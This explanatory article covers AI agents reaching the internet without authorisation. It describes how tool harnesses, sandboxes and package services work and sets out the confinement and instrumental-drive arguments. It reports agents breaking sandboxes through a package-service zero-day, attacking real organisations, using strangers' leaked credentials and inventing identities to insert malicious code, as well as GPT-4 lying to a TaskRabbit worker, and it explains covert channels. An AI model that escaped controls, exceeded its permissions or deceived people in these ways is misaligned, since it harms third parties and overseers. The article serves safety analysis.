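# Unauthorised internet access by AI systems, and what it means for language models with tools

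## What unauthorised internet access means and how a language model reaches a network

Internet access by an AI system is unauthorised when the system goes online although its operator meant to keep it offline, or when it uses permitted access for actions the operator did not approve. The concern began as a theoretical argument about whether people could confine a very capable machine. It became practical once developers connected language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to web browsers, command lines and outside services. In 2026 two leading developers and a British government institute reported real cases.

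### From text to action

A language model produces text. It cannot open a network connection, so other software has to act on what it writes. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, states in its programmers' guide *How tool use works* that the model "never runs anything on its own".

A programmer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a short structured text that names the tool and fills in the inputs, such as "fetch a page" and an address. The software around the model, known as the harness, reads the call, carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then produces more text, which may contain another call. An agent is a language model running in this loop. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents the same division of labour for the models it hosts, and OpenAI's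 *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* also uses "harness" for the part that contains the loop and the execution logic.

The harness runs some tools on the customer's own machines and others, including Anthropic's web search, on the model provider's servers. For the second group, the internet connection starts from the provider's servers, so a firewall around the customer's application has no effect on it.

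According to Anthropic, a model receives a tool's description and the result the tool returns, but never the code that runs in between. So an agent can only infer whether its commands run on an internet-connected machine, based on its instructions and the commands' output, and both can be misleading.

Security researchers treat what a model decides and what a computer permits as separate problems. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review of 39 papers, Rashidi (2026) argues that a well-behaved model can still do damage if the surrounding system permits everything, and that an attacker who influences a model gains nothing if the system blocks the action. The second claim holds only if the block can't be bypassed. One study in the review tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code and found that 69% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on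 the kind of bypass.

### A package request, link by link

Operators usually run an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what the code can access or change. The sandbox is often a container, which separates a group of programs from the others on a shared machine. A virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer, gives stronger separation. An outbound network control is a rule or device that restricts which connections may leave the sandbox. The strictest common form is an allowlist, a list of the only addresses the sandbox may contact.

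Total isolation is inconvenient because modern programs depend on packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI, the registry for Python. A common compromise is a package service, an internal server that supplies packages so that the sandbox doesn't have to contact the public registry. In its technical report on a security incident that July, OpenAI (2026) described a research environment that used one. Each run had its own container, and staff set the network boundary separately from the container.

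Suppose an agent in such an environment has to analyse a spreadsheet, and its program needs pandas, a popular Python package that the sandbox lacks.

1. The model writes a tool call containing the command `pip install pandas`. So far there is only text. If the operator has supplied no tool for running commands, the text has no effect.
2. The harness reads the call. It may run the command, reject it, or hold it until a person or a second model approves.
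3. The command runs in the container. The installer looks up where to find packages, and the operator has set that address to the internal package service instead of PyPI. The container's own settings determine whether the agent may install anything at all.
4. The installer tries to connect to the package service. The outbound network control checks the destination, finds it on the allowlist and lets the connection through. A command that went straight to PyPI would fail at this link.
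5. The package service checks the credential that came with the request. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder use an account or service. If the service already has a copy of pandas, it sends the copy and no traffic touches the internet.
6. If it has no copy, the service connects to PyPI itself, downloads the package and passes it on. PyPI gives packages to anyone, so a download needs no further permission. Publishing a package there would require an account.
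7. The installer prints a message, the harness adds that message to the conversation, and the model continues.

The sandbox never had a direct internet connection during this sequence, but text from the model caused a machine to contact a public website and bring something back. This access was authorised, since the operator built the route for this purpose. But the route stays narrow only because, at the sixth link, the package service fetches nothing except packages. The service's own software enforces that restriction. The outbound network control cannot enforce it, because every request appears there as a permitted connection to a permitted address.

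A flaw in the service can therefore break the isolation of an otherwise secure sandbox. If an agent can make the service fetch any address, the service becomes a relay to the whole internet. Tech Wire Asia (2026) concluded from the OpenAI incident that package registries, software mirrors and other approved dependencies are part of the containment boundary. Credentials can also weaken the fifth link. OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same credential for the package service, and a shared credential shows that a request comes from somebody with access but not which agent sent it.

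### A broken barrier, an open path, a misused permission

Public accounts of the 2026 incidents tend to conflate different kinds of events. The headline of Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* suggests a repeat of earlier escapes, but the article states that the agents did not break out of anything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes weaknesses that let agents "escape sandboxes, and reach external infrastructure", and cites Anthropic and OpenAI together, although only OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox.

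In OpenAI's case, an agent got past controls meant to keep it offline. The company was testing its models' hacking skills in sandboxes without direct internet access. OpenAI reported that when one agent tried to connect to the internet, the outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package service by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about.

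In Anthropic's incidents, the models had an open path to the internet. They were attempting capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the player must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, an outside firm that supplied the test environment. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, when it did. (Anthropic (2026) later found a fourth incident, from January of that year.) The staff meant the model to be offline, but no control enforced this. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. The company has an interest in that reading, but by its account the models did not have to break through any barrier to get online.

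In the British case, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents open internet access so that they could download tools for a hacking exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of 122 runs. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project using invented online identities.

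These distinctions concern how a model reached the internet, not how much harm followed. Anthropic's models got online without a clever exploit and went on to break into real companies' systems. One organisation's cases can also fall under different headings. About six weeks before the July break-out, some OpenAI agents that were allowed web access through a filtered service used it to write to the site Hugging Face with strangers' exposed credentials.

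The distinctions determine what a case can be evidence of. A broken barrier is evidence of ability, since the model had to find a flaw and exploit it. An open path is almost no evidence of that ability, but it shows how a model behaves when its environment contradicts its instructions. A working allowlist would have prevented the access. Misused permission is harder to prevent with network controls, because the operator wants to allow the connection. The same website may offer a useful download and a form for sending messages to strangers. Rashidi found that none of the access-control work in the review dealt with harmless but out-of-scope actions by agents, although one study had measured them at rates of up to 17.1%. That figure covers all kinds of unrequested actions by coding agents, so it is not a rate of internet misuse.

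It is also hard to decide what counts as unapproved once agents have open internet access. AISI acknowledged that it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet, so the judgement that they overstepped rests on what the task implied. That seems enough when agents invent people to slip malicious code past a volunteer, but milder cases will be open to argument.

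### Whose permission

At least four parties can allow or refuse something an agent does online. The developer trains the model and decides which safeguards come with it. The operator runs the harness and the sandbox. The user sets the task, and the owner of the system the agent connects to decides who may enter it. One organisation can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI did when it tested its own models in its own sandboxes.

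Each party can give permission only for what it controls. An operator's allowlist can let a model reach a machine, but it doesn't show that the machine's owner permits the access. In the AISI tests, the institute had approved internet access and, as a trusted tester, could switch off the developers' cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous security-related requests. Neither permission was binding on GitHub, the code-hosting site where much of the activity took place, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. In the Anthropic incidents, the model had been instructed to attack a target, but the three organisations whose systems it entered had never agreed to be targets.

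Having a working credential does not mean having permission to use it. OpenAI's agents found working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users exposed on the public web. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning that using them was "arguably unauthorized."

British law uses the same test. Under section 17 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person's access to a program or data is unauthorised if that person is not entitled to control such access and lacks consent from someone who is. Approval from a user or operator authorises access only if they are entitled to control access to the computer.

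American courts are still working out how anti-hacking law applies to AI agents. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* in 2016 that a platform may shut out a third party even where users have willingly shared their credentials. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser agent shops on Amazon through customers' accounts, under the federal anti-hacking statute and other laws. A district court granted Amazon an injunction in March 2026 because the agent had permission from customers but not from Amazon. The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction in August, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported in September that the appeals court's ruling stood.

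According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges decided the appeal on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, not on whether a customer can consent for Amazon. They reasoned that the customer had, and not Perplexity, because Perplexity's servers sent instructions to the customer's machine and never contacted Amazon's servers directly. The court left claims for breach of contract open, and it left room for a different result where an agent has more autonomy or the company's servers make the connection themselves. An agent in a developer's sandbox, with no customer's computer in between, looks much more like those last cases. Both countries' statutes apply to what a person does, so a court would first have to decide which person or company was behind the agent's act, and an agent can exceed its operator's permission without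 anyone having committed an offence.

### Two neighbouring risks

When people talk about AI systems "escaping", they often mean a different event, in which a model copies its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model. An agent's commands normally run in a sandbox, while the weights are stored on other machines, so getting online from the sandbox brings the agent no closer to copying itself. Anthropic stated that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three incidents it first reported, and that the test machines had no access to the company's sensitive internal systems. The two risks are more closely related when an agent gets into its developer's own systems. OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to part of the company's research infrastructure, and OpenAI afterwards announced measures that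 included tighter control over model weights.

Unauthorised access also differs from ordinary misuse, in which a person directs a model to attack somebody. In that case the agent does what its user wants, but without the victim's permission. In the 2026 test incidents, the agents took actions against outsiders that nobody had asked for. Prompt injection falls between the two. An outsider hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads them acts for the outsider, using access that its operator granted for something else. A human attacker is behind the act, but the operator still has not authorised that use of the connection.

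## The theoretical argument for keeping capable AI systems offline

Computer scientists were studying how a program might get information out of a closed environment long before capable AI systems existed. The later argument for keeping such systems off the internet adds the claim that a system good at pursuing its goals will have some use for what the internet provides, almost whatever those goals are.

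### Programs that leak

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer can stop the program from reading other files, but it is harder to stop it from passing the confidential data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. Such a leak generally leaves no evidence, unlike a fault that makes the program compute wrong answers.

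Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read later. Others use features that weren't built for communication. If the operating system prevents one program from opening a file while another is writing to it, the confined program can open a file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0. A program outside tries to open the same file and learns the bit from whether the attempt fails. Two more files work as clocks, so each side knows when the other is ready. Given enough time, the confined program can leak a whole document this way. A program can also vary how heavily it loads the machine while another program measures the slowdown. Lampson called a path like this, which was never meant to carry information, a covert channel.

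The simplest remedy was total isolation, which meant that a confined program could not call any other program. Lampson thought this "quite impractical", because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. A more workable rule was to confine any program that a confined program calls, unless the customer trusts it. This rule is meant to prevent failures like the 2026 break-out through OpenAI's package service.

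In Lampson's account, the dishonest party is the program's owner, and the program has no aims of its own. Writers on AI kept the closed environment but supposed that the program itself was trying to escape.

### A prisoner with reasons to leave

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) responded to Eric Drexler's argument that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only limited data access to jailers who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of the prisoner's thinking would take about five minutes of the jailers' time. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner, given years of their own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

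The speed advantage is real, but more thinking time doesn't supply facts about the jailers that are unavailable through the limited data access, and the advice takes effect only as fast as the jailers read it and act on it. The example also gives no reason why a machine would want to leave.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a sufficiently advanced system will have certain tendencies, or "drives", unless its designers explicitly counteract them. These drives need not involve any feeling. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, and nothing in its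 goal counts against doing so. It also has a reason to keep copies of itself in different places, so that losing one matters less. In a version of the example on Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems, a robot that learned about the computers connected to the internet would be motivated to break into them and use them for chess.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom split the reasoning into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so an intelligent system can't be relied on to have good aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful for nearly everything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom recommended confinement only as a supplement to work on a system's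 motives.

### The argument and its premises

Together these works support the following argument:

1. More resources and more information help with many different goals.
2. The internet offers money, computing power, people to persuade and places to store copies.
3. A step onto the internet is hard to reverse.
4. So operators should withhold access until they have good reason to trust the system.

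The claim about resources can be stated mathematically. Let $V(R)$ be the best expected result an agent can achieve for its goal with resources $R$. Extra resources $r$ add options without removing any, since the agent can leave them unused, so $V(R+r) \ge V(R)$. This means that more resources never hurt, but the agent has a reason to acquire them only if the gain outweighs the effort, time and risk of discovery involved. If $c(r)$ measures these combined drawbacks, the condition is $V(R+r) - V(R) > c(r)$.

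The premise that a system would gain from internet access is strongest for open-ended goals, such as winning as many chess games as possible. A system that only has to add two numbers has nothing to gain from it. Some goals even give a system reason to avoid using more resources, and the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of a system that aims to use as few as possible. But the premise also holds for a small task that the agent can't finish offline. For example, an agent that needs the Python library pandas to analyse a spreadsheet has a use for the internet if the installation fails.

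The second premise explains why these writers worried about the internet in particular. A telephone line or a robot arm would give a system some of the same opportunities, but an internet connection gives it all of them at once and requires no body. An online system can also try to persuade strangers until one agrees, whereas an offline system has to win over one of the few people who deal with it, and they may have been warned. If each stranger independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping, contacting 3,000 of them would give about a 95% chance that at least one helped.

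The idea that an AI system could copy itself is a weaker part of the premise for today's language models. An agent that gets online from a sandbox can leave files or programs elsewhere, but it normally can't reach its own weights. To get money or rent computers, an agent usually needs accounts and has to pass payment checks, which slow it down but don't necessarily stop it.

Some uses of internet access are harder to reverse than others. Cutting the connection stops new traffic, but it doesn't recall a message, change the mind of someone the system has persuaded, or delete a file that others have copied. Since leaks often leave no trace, the operator may not even know there is anything to undo. But downloading one public package leaves almost nothing to reverse. The premise that access is hard to reverse is therefore a better argument against letting a system send, publish and pay than against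 letting it read.

A connection meant only for reading can carry messages out, though, much like the channels on Lampson's list. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, made this point in passing in 2002. His examples of things a real AI could obviously use to escape included "input-only access" to an internet connection that can send arbitrary GET requests. A GET request is the message a browser sends to ask for a page. The sender can put text of its choosing in the address it requests, and whoever runs the receiving server can read that text. Some badly designed websites also carry out actions, such as deleting a record, when they receive such a request.

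To reach the conclusion from these premises, the operator must also weigh the possible harm of access against its value. If $p$ is the chance that the system misuses its access, $H$ the irreversible harm that would result and $B$ the value of the access, the operator should withhold it when $pH > B$. Trusting the system then requires evidence that $p$ is low, which is hard to get. A system that behaves well offline has had no chance to misuse the internet, and testing it with real access runs the risk that the test is meant to measure.

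One answer is to build better test environments. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) followed up their 2016 paper on AI containment with guidelines for sandboxing software that would let researchers study a system while limiting information leaks, manipulation of staff and cyberattacks from inside. Such a sandbox could include an imitation of the internet, but the results would be informative only if the system treated the imitation as it would the real internet. Staff would also have to be sure that it was an imitation. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, staff believed an environment was closed when it was connected to the real internet.

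### Talking the gatekeeper round

Even a sealed system has to give its answers to somebody, and that person might be persuaded to let it out. Yudkowsky tried to demonstrate this with role-plays that became known as AI-box experiments. In a private chat channel, one person played a superhuman AI and another played a gatekeeper determined to keep it confined. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, and promised them $10 and $20 respectively if they kept it confined, but both let it out. The second game took around four hours, according to his mailing-list message *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002).

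After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a protocol for future ones. The gatekeeper must keep talking for an agreed minimum time but may resist in any way, including by simply refusing. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily agrees to release the AI. Both players must consent before either reveals anything beyond the outcome.

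The games are a counterexample to the claim that a person who has resolved to say no will keep saying no whatever the other side writes. If ordinary human persuasion over a text channel could change a gatekeeper's mind, a plan that relies on resolve alone is weak. The games can't show how often this would happen, because there were only two, both had the same persuader, and Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated confinement and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

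Without the transcripts, it is hard to tell what the games showed. The gatekeepers may have met an argument that would also work on someone guarding a real machine, or they may have given in for a reason that applies only in a game, such as that releasing a pretend AI harms nobody and might make people take the danger more seriously. Hal Finney, a member of the mailing list, asked what the gatekeepers had imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and suggested questioning them publicly beforehand to see how committed they were. Yudkowsky liked the idea and promised to suggest it next time. Another member, Michael Wiik, asked what the games could prove if the person playing the AI might lie. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper decides what breaks the rules and has to announce the release. This makes the reported outcome more credible but doesn't explain why the gatekeepers gave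 in.

Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret because anyone who read one could say they would never have fallen for that argument, and without one they can't be so sure. He is right, but the secrecy also prevents readers from checking whether the argument was any good.

Later games had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player called Tuxedage reported winning as the AI. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes the AI player's loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. A commenter on that post said that the natural response to a real confined AI would be to think overnight and ask other people. But under Yudkowsky's protocol, if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the players skip the week and carry on. The gatekeeper also has sole authority to release the AI and may not consult real friends. The games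 therefore test a single gatekeeper who can't wait or get help, and a laboratory could easily improve on that arrangement. Yudkowsky proposed versions with a committee of gatekeepers but left them for others to run.

A confined system might get out even if nobody agrees to release it. For example, a person might copy code from one of its answers onto a connected computer because the code looks useful. As a partial remedy, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes building several slightly different systems and showing people an answer only if all of them agree. This check would catch a trick by one system, but probably not a flaw that all of them shared.

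### The price of staying offline

An offline system can't book a flight, check today's news or download a missing software package. Vinge made a similar point against building safety rules into a machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the more dangerous kind. Network restrictions face the same competitive pressure, and the developers of the first web-connected language models decided access was worth having.

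The usual reply is that a system can be very useful without acting in the world. A proof or a medical diagnosis is valuable as text, and a person can check it before acting on it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions. They thought every such system should be physically confined, but that confinement alone would not make it safe. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) describes oracles as strictly safer than general AIs, though people could still be manipulated or come to depend on the answers.

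Roman Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) proposed a protocol for a more secure confinement environment, and claimed only that it might delay the harm from superintelligence while people benefited from it. The delay would be useful if people used it to learn how to make such systems trustworthy. But one laboratory's sandbox can't stop a competitor from connecting an equally capable system to the internet in the meantime, which would make the delay much less useful.

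Ordinary computer security may be enough, and talk of containing superhuman AI may distract from it. Steven Lipner's 1975 comment on the confinement problem partly supports this view. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Lipner concluded that engineers could close most of the channels Lampson identified with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

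The remaining covert channels matter less to an operator who only wants to keep a system offline than they did to Lampson's customer. A covert channel, such as varying the load on a processor, works only if a receiver is already watching for the signal. Lampson's dishonest owner could arrange a receiver in advance, but an AI system trying to make its first outside contact usually has none. A machine is therefore fairly well protected by ordinary means if it has no network connection and its few operators check what leaves the room.

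Few operators run agents that way, because they want packages, shared storage and remote access. Lampson's rule would require them to trust or confine every service they add. Malicious software usually follows a plan its author wrote in advance, but a capable agent can look for new flaws in the particular system that holds it, as OpenAI's did. Ordinary security may still suffice, but containing agents gets harder with every service operators add and every improvement in agents' hacking skills.

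### Systems without lasting goals

Omohundro imagines a robot that wants to win at chess for as long as it exists, but a present-day program may have no such goal. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post by the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, objected that such programs have no goals of their own and that the goals belong to the people who make them.

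*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined the reasoning more closely. Omohundro expected advanced systems to restate their goals as a utility function, which gives every outcome a single numerical score. He based this on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which implies that others can exploit an agent whose choices fit no such score. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it starts with A and pays a cent each time to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, it ends up with A again and has lost three cents.

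The theorem shows that such an agent can lose money. *AI prediction case study 5*, which examines Omohundro's argument, points out that this doesn't directly show the agent will rebuild itself to stop the losses. An agent that rarely meets anyone offering such trades might stay inconsistent indefinitely. The case study also notes that many people don't behave as the theory predicts. For the theory to hold, either AI systems would need to have different motives from these people, or the same people would need to develop the drives if they became superintelligent. The case study calls this potentially plausible but finds no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), Olle Häggström criticised the theory from four directions and judged the criticisms far from conclusive, but strong enough to call for caution about its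 predictions.

The objection weakens some parts of the argument more than others. Hoarding money or spreading copies is useful over a long period, so it makes sense mainly for a system that will still have the same goal next month. An agent that stops when its spreadsheet is finished has little use for either. But while it is working, the task gives it a goal, whether or not that goal is really its own. That is enough to make another route to the internet useful when the operator has blocked the first one. Experiments and incident records are needed to establish whether real models look for such routes, and why.

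## What developers said when they first connected language models to the web

OpenAI wrote about the dangers of web access in 2021, when it gave one of its language models a browser. The limits it set then, and for ChatGPT in 2023, relied partly on software that restricted what the models could do online, and also on the models being too weak to get around it.

### WebGPT's ten commands

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that looked things up before answering a question. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described a text-only browser. At each step the software gave the model a summary that included the question and the text of the current page, and the model had to reply with one of ten commands. It could search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, save a quotation, scroll up or down, jump to the top, go back, or stop in one of two ways. The software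 ignored anything else the model wrote. When the browsing ended, the model wrote an answer from its saved quotations.

The researchers collected about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. They used about 16,000 of the comparisons for training and kept the rest for evaluation. People preferred the best version's answers to those written by the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

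The model had live web access during training as well as in use, and the paper has a short section on the risks. Its main example is a model that could fill in forms and might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its answer. The model would not need a human to demonstrate this. If it did so by chance during reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, the training would probably reinforce it. Unlike the behaviour of Omohundro's chess robot, this requires no lasting goal, only a reward that a false reference can increase.

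Nakano and colleagues judged the risk from WebGPT very low because the model could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links, and it seemed far too weak to break out of these limits. The limits were tighter than those of an ordinary read-only connection, since the model couldn't write its own web addresses and so had little chance to hide a message in one. They accepted that a capable enough system could break out, and cited Max Harms's science-fiction novel *Crystal Society* for the idea. The OpenAI agent that got out through the package service in July 2026 did something close to this.

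Since the second reason weakens as models improve, Nakano and colleagues concluded that the burden of proving web access safe should grow with a model's capabilities, "even at train time". They suggested tripwire tests to catch early any attempt by a model to exploit its situation. But they didn't specify what evidence would meet the burden, or who would judge it.

### The dispute over precedent

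Critics on AI safety forums mostly accepted that GPT-3 with a browser was harmless, but they objected to where the work was heading. One critic described WebGPT as roughly reinforcement learning on the internet and thought this was one of the worst directions the field could take, because it would reward actions whose side effects were permanent and hard to supervise. The critic also expected other developers to copy it.

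The description was only partly accurate. The team trained some models by reinforcement learning in the live browser, but left them out of its main evaluation because the method added little. The main models were trained to imitate human demonstrators. They then produced up to 64 answers per question, and a separate model picked the best. The critic was more accurate about where the field was heading, since reinforcement learning has become a normal part of training agents.

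In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Jacob Hilton, one of WebGPT's authors, responded to the worry about letting AI "out of the box". Hilton argued that the more capable a model is, the less access it needs to cause harm. Restrictions therefore have to be severe to make a meaningful difference, and severe restrictions make research much harder. Working with weak models in the meantime reveals problems while little is at stake, and gives organisations practice in handling them. Hilton did suggest thinking carefully before training models on tasks that require real-world side effects.

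The critic answered that Hilton's first point is a reason to tighten restrictions rather than abandon them. Even partial restrictions could make it harder for a model to learn how the world works and how to manipulate people. That benefit was probably small for GPT-3, which had already learned from an enormous amount of web text before it had a browser.

Another participant, who had discussed the risks with the WebGPT team early on, would rather have weaker models with more access than stronger models kept offline. They argued that a laboratory that depends on keeping a dangerous model offline is in an unstable position, because a single leak could be catastrophic. They also argued that an early case of a web-connected model gaming its reward would do almost no damage and teach people a lot.

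Much of this disagreement is about how developers behave. Early failures are useful if developers respond by tightening the limits or holding back the next model until they have better evidence. If they extend access from one model to the next out of habit, the critics' worry about precedent is justified even though the first model was harmless.

### The replication test of GPT-4

ChatGPT had no internet access when it launched in November 2022, although it could appear to have it. In *Misconceptions about large language models*, the software developer Simon Willison describes seeing many people paste in a web address and ask for a summary.

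Before OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023, it asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, to test whether the model could replicate autonomously. ARC's testing team, now called METR, uses this term to mean that an AI could keep itself running on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks, says that ARC placed GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this program could make money and set up more copies of itself if it started with a cloud server, a small sum and an account with a language-model service. Each copy would use a model through an account, so the test concerned an agent spreading online and didn't require GPT-4 to steal its own weights.

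ARC's tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding the agent's traces. ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, and OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating by itself.

But ARC had tested only earlier versions of the model and could not fine-tune them (train them further) for the task. Those versions had been held back partly by weakness in handling long texts and solving problems, and the released version was better at both. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for either.

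Press coverage of the test focused on one episode, in which GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked, half-joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one, and claimed to have a vision impairment.

ARC Evals' own account of the test, *The TaskRabbit example*, describes the help the model had. In the prompt, ARC told the model to hire a human and gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. ARC had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher carried out each click and keystroke the model requested. When the model got stuck on a CAPTCHA and planned to pass it to another copy of itself, the researcher replaced that reasoning with a hint to ask the worker. The last CAPTCHA expired before the model could submit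 the answer, and the researcher ended the run.

GPT-4 came up with the excuse about eyesight itself, so the episode is evidence that it would deceive a stranger to get a task done. There is only weak evidence here that the model could have done the task on its own.

Some forum commenters thought the approach reckless, because a system able to pass a replication test might escape during it. In this run, a person performed every browsing action and could have refused, which is a real safeguard but very slow. In the team's later study, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four simple agents that combined language models with tools. According to ARC Evals, people in that study no longer helped an agent that was stuck and intervened only to get past refusals. The phishing task targeted a volunteer, and the agents could not email anyone outside the organisation. Kinniment and colleagues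 warned that once a system can replicate and adapt, it may become much harder to put an upper limit on what else it can do.

GPT-4's weakness at hacking was another reason to expect little harm from it in 2023. Outside security experts found that it could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building exploits, the programs that take advantage of such flaws. By July 2026 OpenAI's agents could do both, so the GPT-4 results can't be used to judge the risk from current models.

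### Plugins

Nine days after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI announced tools that let ChatGPT fetch information, run code and use other companies' services. Its announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), described different limits for each kind of tool.

OpenAI's browsing plugin was a text-based browser that could only make GET requests, which ask for pages. It couldn't submit forms, which most purchases and posts require. OpenAI wrote that the limit "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain risks. Some risk remained because a GET request can still carry a message out. The browser also ran on a service isolated from the rest of OpenAI's systems, obeyed websites' instructions not to crawl them, and showed users which sites it had visited.

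The second tool, the code interpreter, ran Python programs that the model wrote. Code is far more flexible than a set of browser commands, so OpenAI was stricter with it. The programs ran in a sandbox with a firewall, and network controls blocked them from the internet. OpenAI acknowledged that this made the tool less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

OpenAI intended ChatGPT to reach outside services through third-party plugins. A company described its service in a file that the model could read, and the model could then call the service as a tool. The first plugins came from companies including Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Zapier, which links other companies' software. According to *What Did OpenAI Do This Week?* (2023), the Zapier plugin alone let ChatGPT search, update and write in more than 5,000 apps.

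ChatGPT's own browser could not submit a form, but ChatGPT could change records and send messages through the Zapier plugin. The limits on the browser and the code interpreter did not restrict these actions. What a model could do through a plugin depended on the operations the outside company offered, the permissions the user granted, and any restrictions OpenAI placed on plugins.

OpenAI knew that plugins created new risks. Its red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse information. OpenAI used the findings to restrict risky behaviour and show users more clearly when a plugin was operating.

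### Gradual deployment and its critics

OpenAI said it was releasing plugins because users wanted them and because a gradual release would show how people used them and what went wrong. It started with a small number of developers and paying subscribers, and planned to widen access as it learned more. Hilton made a similar argument for studying problems while the stakes were low.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, objected in its *AI Safety Newsletter #1* that plugins would give future autonomous systems easy access to the real world. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic connected its model to Zapier, and the Center thought OpenAI had probably put pressure on Anthropic to do so. The timing fits that explanation, but Anthropic may already have been working on the connection, since a week is a short time to plan and build one.

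The physicist Max Tegmark made a broader complaint in a 2023 essay that compared AI to the approaching asteroid in the film *Don't Look Up*. *Four Don’t Dos That We Already Did With AI* quotes his summary of the conventional wisdom on avoiding an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves itself. According to that wisdom, people should not teach a powerful AI to code, connect it to the internet, give it a public API (an interface that lets outside software use the AI) or start an arms race. The piece concludes that developers had already done all four.

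Tegmark's list was about powerful AI, and ARC's test suggested that GPT-4 was not yet powerful in that sense. OpenAI could therefore connect GPT-4 without much immediate danger. But a gradual release mainly limits how many people use a connection, and the critics were worried about which models would be connected a few years later. To answer them, OpenAI would have had to say what evidence it would require before connecting each stronger model. In 2021 its own researchers had asked for a rising burden of proof, but OpenAI set no such test in the plugins announcement.

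### From plugins to an open standard

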